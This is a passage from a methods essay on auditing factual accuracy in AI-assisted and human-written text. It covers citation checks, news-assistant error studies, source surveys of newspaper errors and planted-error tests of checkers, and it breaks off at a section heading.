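When a source doesn't mention an event, an auditor has to avoid treating that as evidence that the event did not happen, unless it is the kind of source that would certainly have mentioned it. Perplexity made this mistake in the EBU test when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on GPB's website and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not. An auditor can use a complete list of a company's directors to refute the claim that someone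 was a director, but usually can't use a news story about the company to do so.

An unsupported claim is a fault even if it is true, because readers cannot check it. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in the answer were in neither of the sources it cited. The journalist who evaluated the answer found it nearly impossible to tell which of those figures were true.

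To estimate how many not-found claims are false, the auditor can check a random sample of them against other sources. Suppose an audit of 1,000 claims classifies 90 as not found. The auditor draws 30 of these, confirms 18, refutes six and cannot settle the other six. Between 20% and 40% of the sampled claims are therefore false, which suggests about 18 to 36 of the 90, before allowing for sampling error. Checking a claim this way takes much longer than opening a cited document, so many audits check only whether the cited documents support the claims.

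### How a faulty source hides an error

When a false claim matches its source, a common reason seems to be that the source is out of date, like the 2023 story behind Copilot's count of NATO members. When the BBC asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a 2006 BBC article, which may have been accurate when it appeared. In another case, Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without telling the reader it was satire.

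Errors can also pass through a chain of sources. If an article cites an encyclopedia entry that misreports a scientific paper, the claim matches the entry but not the paper. Auditors can catch some of these errors by recording the date and type of each source, tracing important claims to the original document, and checking anything that changes over time against a current source. They can also check a random sample of the supported claims against independent evidence, as they do with the not-found claims. Without that sample, an audit measures how faithfully a text reports its sources, which may differ considerably from its accuracy.

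### Claims without a cited source

Most news articles have no footnotes, so the auditor has to work out what each claim is based on. An auditor inside the newsroom can ask for the reporter's notes, recordings and e-mails. An outsider has to use public material such as laws, court filings, company accounts and recordings of meetings.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, give several examples of errors that such checks can uncover. They compared an article in the Suncoast News with the transcript of the Board of Commissioners meeting it reported on. Most of the article's quotations were not in the transcript, though many resembled something a speaker had said. Another newspaper, the Advocate-Messenger, wrote in an article about its own history that it was printed five days a week, when it was printed only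 twice a week.

An auditor should compare quotations with the source word for word, because a language model that rewrites an article may also reword the quotations in it. A British union leader told the BBC that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" but kept the quotation marks. The meaning is close, so an auditor who checked only the meaning could miss the change. In the EBU test, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had a significant problem with at least one quotation. If the only written record is a machine-made transcript, the auditor should listen to the recording, because the transcript may also contain errors.

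When a claim comes from an unrecorded interview, the auditor can only ask the person interviewed, as the next section describes. Claims with no available evidence belong in a separate count, because treating them as correct would favour articles that rely on private conversations over articles that link to their documents.

### How often people misreport their sources

Medical journals provide the best evidence of how often people make unsupported claims when writing without a language model. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked 32,074 "quotations" in total. In this field, a quotation is any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so people almost certainly wrote nearly all of them.

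Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. About half of the errors, or 8.0% of quotations, were major, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. One major error was a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose sources never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the original study described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

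Error rates varied so widely between studies that Baethge and Jergas calculated another study of this kind could plausibly find an overall rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between journals, but some comes from the auditors' rules. Many studies counted secondary quotations as errors. A secondary quotation cites a review article for a claim that the review took from another paper. Such a claim may be true, and an auditor using the four verdicts above would record it as supported if the review contains it. Raters applying the same rules agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported one.

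The error rate also depends on whether errors are divided by references or by quotations. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, on average 1.56 times in the studies that counted. If 1,000 references contain 250 errors, that is 25% of references but only 16% of quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, estimated an error rate of 25.4%. The newer analysis found a lower rate, 16.9%, because it estimated the number of quotations wherever a study had counted only references. When the researchers applied this method to the 28 studies in the 2015 paper, the rate fell to 17.0%. They found no sign of improvement over the whole period.

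These figures imply that most medical articles contain an unsupported claim. If 8% of quotations have a major error and errors are independent, an article with 20 quotations has an 81% chance of containing at least one. The real share of such articles is probably lower because errors cluster. Even so, an audit of AI-assisted text that reports only the share of articles with an unsupported claim could easily find a high figure that human authors would match.

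### Wikipedia articles flagged as AI text

Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. In the summer of 2025 it audited its participants' work, as it describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. It ran 3,078 new articles written since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half of the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles.

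Only 7% of the articles had invented references, the problem the reviewers had expected. More than two-thirds of the articles, at least 119, failed verification because they contained plausible sentences whose cited sources were real and relevant but did not include the information. An audit that only checked whether the sources existed would have passed most of these articles.

The review had no human-written comparison group. The staff checked only flagged articles, and they knew that a detector had flagged them. New editors also make mistakes without a chatbot, and the medical figures show that even experienced authors often misreport their sources. The two-thirds figure alone is therefore weak evidence that AI text is worse. Stronger evidence is that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles. Students writing without AI probably wouldn't fail that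 often, given that the rate of major errors among medical authors was 8%. But Wiki Education did not publish a count of sentences, so the difference between flagged and unflagged articles remains unknown.

The audit also doesn't show how many of the other 2,900 articles have the same problem. Wiki Education could find out with fairly little effort by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged articles from the same courses, without telling them which articles had been flagged.

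Its follow-up, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), does not include such a sample or a new failure rate. It does report that the share of student work flagged by Pangram peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after the organisation introduced training and automatic warnings. Staff now remove flagged text from live articles, and contributors who want to restore it have to confirm every claim and quote the passage it came from. This amounts to a document audit carried out by the writer. The fall in flags is encouraging, but part of it may come from students disguising AI text better. Wiki Education mentions tools that make such text look human, and it has no good way to estimate how much AI text Pangram misses.

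### American newspapers

Russell and colleagues used a comparison group. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 4.0% mixed. They then reviewed 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and counted a claim as hallucinated if it was false or unfaithful to its source. They found at least one such claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and five of those labelled human-written.

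The Wilson interval for 41 in 100 is 32% to 51%, and for five in 100 it is 2.2% to 11.2%. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the difference is less certain, because the human-written group had only five faulty articles. The published ratio of 8.2 therefore has a wide 95% interval, from about 3.4 to 20.

Russell and colleagues do not explain, in the main text or the appendix, how the reviewers checked the claims or whether the two groups were matched by topic. Matching would have mattered because AI use was much more common in articles about weather, science and health than in those about crime or war, and at some newspaper chains than at others. If the newspapers that use AI most also have the fewest editors, their articles might contain more errors whether or not AI wrote them. It is also unclear whether the reviewers knew how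 the articles had been labeled. The paper's authors include staff of Pangram Labs, which has an interest in showing that its labels matter, though that is not evidence of a mistake.

The 5% for human-written articles looks too low to be a full count of errors. In the surveys described earlier, people named in American newspaper stories found objective errors in 48% of them. The definitions of error differ, but reviewers also cannot detect most of the errors that a person named in the article would notice, such as a wrong job title or a misunderstood remark. If the reviewers missed the same share of errors in both groups, the real figure for AI-generated articles is well above 41%. The comparison would be biased if errors in AI text are easier to catch, for instance because they more often concern facts that anyone can look up.

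Even taken at face value, the results do not imply that most faulty articles came from a language model. If both groups were random samples, about 4,000 of the roughly 9,800 articles labelled AI-generated contained a hallucinated claim, compared with about 8,500 of the 169,400 labelled human-written. The estimate of 8,500 is uncertain, and the true number could be anywhere from about 3,600 to 19,000.

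The audit also left out the mixed articles, which made up 43% of those flagged for AI use. These probably include much of the text that a model drafted and a person edited, so the error rate for that kind of writing is still unknown.

### AI assistants answering news questions

The BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the largest of these audits. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared news questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added their own questions. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded 3,062 answers. The published rates come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

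| Problem | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of those graded | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

The EBU counted an accuracy issue as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. When it also counted smaller issues, 81% of answers had at least one.

The 45% includes answers with missing context or no links, which are not factual errors, although it is often quoted as an error rate. The 20% is closer to an error rate, but it is a rate per answer and doesn't directly measure the share of claims that were wrong.

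The sourcing figure combines different faults too. It includes answers that cited nothing specific, as 42% of Gemini's did. Gemini accounted for 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing problems. Together, the other three assistants had such problems in 18% of their answers, and significant issues of any kind in about 34%. The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's results. Each question began by asking for the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles.

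The choice of questions mattered as well. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because everyone used the same 30 questions, the 2,709 answers are much less informative about news questions in general than answers to 2,709 different questions would be.

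The broadcasters' project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist had reported. This removes false alarms, so it should raise precision, but the EBU describes no similar check of the answers that the journalists had passed. The published rates are therefore more likely to leave out real errors than to include false ones, at least by the journalists' own standards. Because the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, it would be useful for an outside group to repeat the grading.

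The journalists graded raw answers that no editor had seen, so these results do not measure the accuracy of an edited article. The companies have also replaced the models since the test. ChatGPT was using GPT-4o then and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the results appeared in October 2025. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, which suggests that the assistants were improving. But the two rounds differed in other ways. The second used free versions of the assistants, while the first had mostly used paid ones, which should have made the results worse. It also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which should have made them better.

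No later round seems to have followed. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures the following July. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a newer test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This test measures how often an assistant repeats a known falsehood when a question invites it to, rather than how many ordinary answers contain errors, so it does not update the 45%.

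### Checking claims automatically

All of these audits took a lot of human labour, and language models can now do much of the searching. A typical automated verifier splits a text into claims, downloads the cited document and selects the passages most similar to each claim. It then uses a model to check whether those passages support the claim. If the document is short enough, the verifier can give the model the whole text. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites research on models that locate, check and repair the encyclopedia's citations. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for journals that verifies citations in layers. Yet in mid-2026 Wiki Education, which has thousands of new editors to supervise, was still looking for a way to check claims against their sources automatically.

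Several kinds of failure do not depend much on how capable the model is. The verifier may receive a login page or a cookie notice instead of the article. If it then reports "not found", the claim looks unsupported when its source was only unavailable. A verifier that reads only selected passages can miss evidence that is split between a table and a note 30 pages later. If a verifier compares each claim only with the cited document, it will accept the 2006 article about a vaccine trial as readily as a current one.

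Other failures come from misreading the source. In an answer about a man whose murder conviction a court had quashed, ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened their investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The people and events match the article, but the order of events is wrong. Gemini described American tariffs as falling on "fentanyl-related items", but its source presented them as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A verifier that looks mainly for similar wording would probably pass both claims. A strong model that reads the source carefully should catch them, but if it also wrote the text, it may repeat the misreading. Checking with a different model reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

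The auditor can make a verifier's work easier to review by requiring it to quote the passage behind each verdict. A text search can then confirm that the passage appears in the document, and a person can judge in a few seconds whether it supports the claim. A "not found" verdict has no passage to quote, so a person has to search the document to check it.

A verifier's raw results are a poor estimate of the error rate, because they include its false alarms and leave out the errors it misses. The auditor can correct for both by having people check a random sample from each group. Suppose a verifier reads 10,000 claims and reports 1,700 as unsupported. People check 200 of these and agree about 94, or 47%. They also check 400 of the 8,300 claims that it passed and find ten unsupported, or 2.5%. The estimated total is 1,700 × 0.47 + 8,300 × 0.025, or about 1,007 unsupported claims. The true rate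 is thus about 10%, not the 17% that the verifier reported, and its recall is about 79%. (Planted errors, which a later section covers, are another way to measure recall.)

If the claims are independent, the margin of error for this estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. Without the verifier, people would have to check about 1,160 randomly chosen claims, instead of 600, to get the same precision. The verifier nearly halves the work in this example even though more than half of its reports are false alarms. As in an elusion test, the people who check the passed claims should not know that the verifier passed them.

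## Asking the people named in the text

An auditor can use a source survey to check what people said in unrecorded conversations by asking those who took part. The best-known newspaper error rates come from such surveys. But many people never reply, and those who do have interests of their own.

### From Charnley to Maier

*Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) reports that Mitchell Charnley, an editor who became an academic, wanted evidence on the common complaint that "the newspaper is always wrong". In a study published in 1936, he mailed 1,000 articles from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them. He got answers about 591 articles, and respondents reported at least one error in 46% of those. They complained most often about "meaning", followed by wrong names and titles.

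Many of the people who replied told Charnley that the same mistakes had appeared in earlier articles. An auditor who checks an article against older coverage would miss a repeated mistake, but the person it concerns can recognise it. A language model that drafts from a newspaper's archive could easily repeat such mistakes.

Later researchers mostly copied Charnley's method. Charles Brown surveyed people named in 42 Oklahoma weeklies. Fred Berry, who studied three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area, introduced the split between objective and subjective errors. William Blankenburg chose one rural paper in Oregon and one suburban paper in California, Marshall chose two competing papers in Tucson, and Tillinghast worked in San Jose. Jonathan Stray reproduces their results on his blog from *Accuracy Matters*, Maier's 2005 paper:

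| Survey | Stories returned | Errors per story | Stories with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley, 1936 | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Brown, 1965 | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Berry, 1967 | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| Blankenburg, 1968 | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Marshall, 1974 | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
| Tillinghast, 1980 | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Maier, 1999 | 286 | 1.13 | 55% |
| Maier, 2005 | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

The often-quoted 61% includes subjective errors, and the rate for objective errors alone is 48%. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) described the whole 61% as factual inaccuracies, compared it with Charnley's 46%, and concluded that American journalists had become more error-prone. The table gives little support for that conclusion, because the rate was 60% in 1968 and 47% in 1980, the surveys covered different newspapers, and researchers only began to count subjective errors separately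 in 1967.

### How Maier ran the survey

Maier's survey is by far the largest of these. According to Newswatch, the researchers clipped every locally produced, bylined news story from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. They left out sport, columns, reviews and editorials. (They seem to have collected 400 per market, not per paper. Detroit and Philadelphia each had two papers in the study, which would explain why 14 newspapers yielded 4,800 stories and not 5,600.)

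For each story they chose one source, the first person in the article who had witnessed or taken part in the event. A fixed rule like this stops researchers from picking whoever is easiest to reach or most likely to complain. They looked up addresses online and followed up by telephone or e-mail when the details were missing or wrong.

The four-page questionnaire listed types of objective and subjective error. Sources marked the ones they found, rated each on the seven-point severity scale and, if they had not asked the newspaper for a correction, explained why. The researchers collected all 400 stories before sending any questionnaires, because a source might otherwise have mentioned the survey to a reporter, who might then have taken more care with the remaining stories. Sources of the earliest stories therefore waited longer for the questionnaire, and their memories may have faded.

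### Sources who do not reply

Maier's team contacted 4,800 people, and 3,287 (68%) replied. Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008 with 1,000 articles from five Swiss newspapers and another 1,000 from five Italian ones. Half of the Swiss sources replied, but only 15% of the Italian ones.

The published error rates cover only the articles whose sources replied. To see how much the missing replies could change the rate, an auditor can assume first that none of the sources who didn't reply found an error, and then that all of them did. If r is the response rate and e is the error rate among the replies, the overall error rate is r × e under the first assumption and r × e + (1 − r) under the second.

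| Survey | Sent | Replies | Objective error, among replies | If no silent source found one | If every silent source did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33% | 65% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8% | 93% |

The distance between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of people who did not reply, so a bigger sample does not reduce it. For the US survey, sampling error is about 1.7 points either way, but the non-response limits are 32 points apart. The Italian survey rules out almost nothing, and Porlezza and colleagues call its results exploratory.

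The true rates are probably not near these limits, because the sources who did not reply would have to be very different from those who did. But it is hard to tell in which direction they differ. Someone with a grievance has a reason to fill in a four-page questionnaire, but someone with a worse one may have given up on the newspaper. Porlezza and colleagues suspect that some Italians did not reply because they expected the survey to change nothing.

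In the Italian survey, only 5% of the people named in a Sicilian newspaper replied, so the researchers replaced a second southern paper in their plan with a northern one. This was an understandable way to get more replies, but it made the five papers less representative of the country than the original selection would have been.

Non-response also makes comparisons between countries unreliable. The Swiss rate of 60% is higher than the American 48% by a statistically significant margin, but the significance test accounts only for chance. If the sources who didn't respond differed between the two countries, the gap could vanish or reverse. Swiss sources also rated their objective errors as slightly less serious, with an average of 2.5 against 2.8, so they may have reported small mistakes that American sources did not. Porlezza and colleagues sensibly decline to conclude that Swiss newspapers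 are less accurate.

Following up with people helps get more replies. Maier's team used an e-mail invitation, a reminder postcard and three questionnaires, while the European team had time for only one reminder. For a NewsLab study of television news in Cleveland, researchers at Kent State University sent tapes of the broadcasts to 100 people who had appeared in them, and 85 replied. Of these, 18% said the introduction to the story was inaccurate. The rate for all 100 would be 15% if none of the other 15 people found the introduction inaccurate, and 30% if all of them did. That range is much narrower than for any of the newspaper surveys.

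When reminders stop working, the auditor can follow up with a small random sample of the silent sources. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sources reply and 48% of them report an error, which puts the overall rate between 29% and 69%. The auditor picks 60 of the 400 silent sources at random and telephones them repeatedly until 50 have answered, of whom 15 report an error. The rate among these 60 is between 15/60 and 25/60, so the overall rate is between 0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × 15/60 and 0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × 25/60, or 39% and 45%. Using only 60 people adds a few points of sampling error on either side, but the limits are now about seven points apart instead of 40.

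### When reporters disagree with their sources

Sources can also be wrong about what counts as an error. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) showed reporters the sources' complaints about their stories to find out how often the reporters disagreed. Over four weeks in 1980, he mailed nearly every bylined local story in two San Jose newspapers to its main source. The sources returned 270 stories, or 54%, and said 47% of those contained errors.

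The sources alleged 200 errors, not counting those in headlines, which reporters do not normally write. The reporters disputed 78% of them, accepting 46% of the 84 alleged objective errors but only 5% of the 116 subjective ones. They therefore accepted about 45 errors, which can have affected at most 17% of the 270 stories. (Tillinghast says two stories in ten, apparently by treating a share of complaints as a share of stories.) The same stories thus had an error rate of 47% according to the sources, but no more than 17% according to the reporters.

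Reporters also have an interest in whether a complaint is accepted. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints about their work, while younger reporters accepted 14%, although a reporter's experience had no effect on how many errors sources alleged. If reporters had rejected complaints only because the sources were mistaken, both groups should have accepted about the same share. Tillinghast concluded that the real number of errors is probably higher than reporters will admit. If all the reporters had accepted 40%, the total would have been 80 errors instead of 45, assuming that the complaints against older and younger reporters were equally sound.

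Sources are no more willing to blame themselves. When Maier's team asked sources what had caused the errors, they cited the reporter's lack of understanding in 26% of the faulty stories and misinformation from the source in 0.9%.

Complaints may be more likely to hold up when the disputed information is about the source or came from the source. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) lists 18 alleged objective errors and whether the reporters accepted each one. They accepted ten of the 11 that fit this description, including misspelled names and a $2.5 million loss printed as $250,000. They accepted only two of the other seven, which included a dispute over the margin of victory in a vote. These are a few chosen examples, but the pattern is plausible because people usually know how to spell their own names.

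Some of the disputes would be hard for anyone to settle. One article reported that gold hunters could find an average of about $30 worth of gold a day. The source insisted that $30 was the minimum, but the reporter's notes showed that he had said "average" several times. A doctor complained that an article described a baby's head as larger than the rest of its body, when he had meant larger in proportion. He conceded that he might have put it badly, and the sentence was in the reporter's notes. An official had promised new reservoirs for late September, which the reporter called summer and the source called fall.

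Tillinghast counted misquotations as subjective errors because the specific complaints were mostly about judgement, but Maier counted them as objective. They were the most common objective error in Maier's survey, according to figures from Porlezza and colleagues.

| Type of error | US stories | Average severity | Swiss stories | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
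| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |

Headline errors are also hard to classify, because a headline can misstate a fact or merely stress the wrong part of the story. The 48% labeled objective is therefore not purely objective. Without these two types of error, the share of US stories with an objective error could be anywhere from 13% to 45%, depending on how often different errors occurred in the same story.

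### Comparing the article with official records

In 1979 Douglas Kocher and Eugene Shaw proposed to avoid these disputes by comparing articles with official records. The researcher would decide in advance which record to treat as certain for each kind of fact. This is a narrow form of the document audit described in the previous section. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era*, object that few facts in a newspaper have an official record, and that such records can themselves be dubious. They cite the US government's claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

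The gaps in the records seem to be the more serious problem for local news. A council's minutes can show how members voted, but not what a resident told a reporter outside the building. Records are more useful for settling particular complaints than for replacing the survey.

A 2009 study of 14 Irish newspapers combined a survey of sources with separate fact-checking. According to Porlezza and colleagues, only 3.4% of the 134 sources who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. But when the Irish researchers fact-checked 54 articles, they found errors in 29 of them, or 54% (Wilson interval 41% to 66%).

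The two results are compatible, since an article can contain several errors that its source thinks trivial. The fact-check found an error rate similar to those in the American surveys, but anyone who saw only the severity ratings might have thought Irish newspapers unusually accurate. Porlezza's 2019 overview lists the 54% in the same table as the source surveys, although that figure comes from the fact-check.

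### Quotations that nobody gave

In 2024 a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a newspaper in Wyoming, resigned after the nearby Powell Tribune confronted him with evidence that he had fabricated quotations. He conceded that an AI tool he used for writing might have made them up. Baker reported in *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns* that seven people, including the state's governor and the victim of an alleged crime, had disowned their quotations.

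The Enterprise then reviewed everything the reporter had written in his two months there. Fortune (2024) reported that the review had so far found seven stories with AI-generated quotations from six people. The editor called the quotations "very believable". The people he contacted said the quotations sounded like something they would say, but that they had never spoken to the reporter.

Both newspapers were following up a suspicion about one reporter, so their counts don't measure how common invented quotations are. But the case does show why an auditor should first ask people in a questionnaire whether they spoke to the writer at all. People asked only whether the article is accurate may approve an invented quotation because they agree with it.

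### A questionnaire for AI-assisted text

Before sending an article, the auditor saves the published version and numbers its quotations from the source and the claims that the source might be able to judge. A questionnaire could then ask:

1. Did you speak or write to anyone from this publication for the article? If not, does it use something that you said or wrote elsewhere?
2. For each numbered quotation: did you say this in these words, say something similar, or not say it? Where and when did you say it?
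3. For each numbered claim: is it right, is it wrong, or can you not judge? How do you know?
4. What should each wrong claim say? Was it already wrong on the day of publication? Do you have a recording, e-mail or document that shows this?
5. How serious is each error, from 1 (minor) to 7 (major)?
6. Does the article leave out anything essential, or give anything too much or too little weight?
7. Have you told the publication about these errors? If not, why not?
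8. How well do you know the writer?
9. Do you think the writer used AI? If so, what makes you think that?

The second question separates invented quotations from reworded ones, which reporters also produce without AI. The third gives the denominator for the error rate, which is the number of claims the source can judge. If an article has 20 claims and the source can judge seven, one error makes the rate one in seven, not one in 20. The other 13 claims need a document audit or another source.

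The fourth question is there because several of the disputed numbers in San Jose changed after the reporter gathered them. The seventh shows whether an error was still undetected, as most were in Maier's corrections study.

The eighth question helps with comparisons between AI-assisted and human-written articles. Blankenburg found that sources are less critical of reporters they know personally. A mayor may have known the local reporter for years but never have been called about an article that a model drafted from council minutes, and might judge that article more harshly even if it is just as accurate. The auditor can reduce this bias by comparing only the sources who do not know the writer.

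The auditor should also match the two groups of articles by number of sources, as well as by topic and length. Tillinghast's survey found that sources reported errors in 42% of single-source stories and 52% of stories with several sources. People tend to object when someone else's account appears beside their own. A company's spokesperson will probably find few faults in an AI rewrite of the company's press release, even if the release was misleading.

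### Keeping sources from knowing which articles used AI

If sources know that a model helped write an article, they may look harder for errors or blame the model for ordinary ones. The auditor can send everyone the same letter about a study of accuracy and remove bylines and AI labels from the copies of the articles, but some people will already have seen the label in the published version. The auditor asks about AI last so that the question cannot influence the other answers.

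If sources suspect AI about equally often in both groups, the auditor has probably hidden which articles used it. If they suspect it much more often in the AI-assisted articles, the auditor should report the difference and read their reasons. Their suspicion may have made them more critical, but they may also have suspected AI because they found an error. In that case, leaving out everyone who guessed correctly would remove some of the worst articles.

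The writers should not know about the survey either, because an editor who hears about it might check the AI-assisted articles more carefully for a few weeks. Maier delayed his mailing for the same reason.

### People the auditor cannot reach

Some people named in AI-assisted text may be invented. If the auditor drops everyone without contact details, the results will miss inventions like these, which are among the worst errors in such text. The auditor should instead record the outcome of trying to contact each person named.

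| What happens | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The source replies | Use the answers |
| The message arrives, but the source does not reply | Non-response |
| The person exists, but the message bounces or has no address to go to | Non-response, counted separately |
| The auditor finds no trace of the person | Unresolved, for further investigation |
| Reliable evidence shows that the person does not exist | Objective error |
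| The article names nobody with first-hand knowledge | Outside the survey |

Suppose an auditor samples 200 AI-assisted articles, of which eight name nobody suitable. That leaves 192 sources, one from each remaining article. Of these, 110 reply, and 50 of those who reply report an error. Another 50 do not reply, 20 are real people whom the auditor cannot reach, and the auditor finds no record of the other 12. After asking the writers and the organisations concerned, the auditor establishes that nine of the 12 do not exist.

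The replies alone give an error rate of 50 in 110, or 45%. Counting the nine invented people as errors raises it to 59 in 119, or 50%. The other 73 articles remain unresolved, so the rate for all 192 could be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

Failing to find someone does not prove that a model invented them. Many private people have little presence online, and newspapers sometimes change people's names to protect them. If the same search fails for 2% of the people in the comparison group of human-written articles and 6% of those in AI-assisted ones, invented people may explain much of the difference, provided that both groups quote similar kinds of people.

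### Settling disputed errors

An auditor who does not know which articles are AI-assisted should compare each alleged objective error with recordings, e-mails or other documents, and mark it as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. If sources allege 100 such errors and the auditor confirms 45, refutes 25 and leaves 30 unresolved, between 45 and 75 of them are real. The auditor also needs a rule for articles that faithfully report a source's mistake, as the case of the gold hunters shows. The best rule is to record separately, as with cited documents, whether the claim is true and whether it matches what the source said.

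Sources may also have overlooked errors or been content to leave them uncorrected, so the auditor should check a random sample of the quotations they approved against the recordings. In a case like the one in Wyoming, this could reveal that the interview never took place.

Recordings may be more common for one group of articles than for the other. If reporters tend to record an interview when they want a model to transcribe it, the auditor will be able to confirm more of the alleged errors in AI-assisted articles. Counting only confirmed errors would then make those articles look worse by comparison. To avoid this, the auditor can compare only the recorded quotations from each group.

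A newsroom could run such a survey continuously. Stray suggests checking 60 of every 1,000 stories a month, either by asking sources or by having a reporter who did not work on the story verify it. He puts the margin of error at about ten points for one month and six for three months. For an error rate near 50%, the standard formula gives about 12 points for one month and seven for three. Samples of this size would be enough to detect a large change in the error rate after the newsroom introduces an AI tool, but not a small one. These margins also assume that every source replies.

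## Measuring what the checkers themselves miss

An audit counts only the errors that its checkers notice. If 60 claims in a sample are wrong and the checkers find 70% of such errors, the audit will report about 42. A larger sample does not help, because the checkers will miss the same share of its errors. The auditor can measure that share by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the checkers miss.

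### Planting the errors

The auditor starts by writing realistic errors, basing their types and proportions on the confirmed errors from an earlier audit. For AI-assisted text, these should include interpretations that go beyond the source as well as wrong numbers. Errors that are too obvious make a useless test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, but had to replace the first set because it was too easy. The later sets included deletions, such as removing a sentence about how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

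Each planted error must also be a real error that a checker could find. If the auditor changes a number in an article, the source should still show the right one. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in court opinions and legal briefs, then asked legal analysts to judge a small sample of altered and original ones. The analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of the intended answers, so some of the "wrong" citations may have been acceptable. Counting acceptable citations as missed errors makes a checker's recall look too low.

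The auditor puts the errors in copies that the publisher will never release, keeps those copies out of the publishing system, and logs every change. Each copy should contain only a few errors, because an article full of them makes the checker more suspicious. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper for a similar reason.

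The copies then go into the checkers' ordinary queue with the usual deadlines, because people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully. A newsroom can tell its staff that planted errors will sometimes appear, without saying when.

The auditor should not reveal how many errors there are, even to a language model. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with known language errors and stated a number of errors that was either two too low or two too high. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number than when given the lower one, or 82% to 94% of the four-error gap between the two numbers. The counts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, but these models reported too few errors regardless of the instructions.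 For one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported a single genuine error when given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more.

Before scoring the results, the auditor decides what counts as finding an error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. A complaint that a paragraph is unclear would not qualify. The auditor then calculates recall separately for each type of error.

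### From recall to a total

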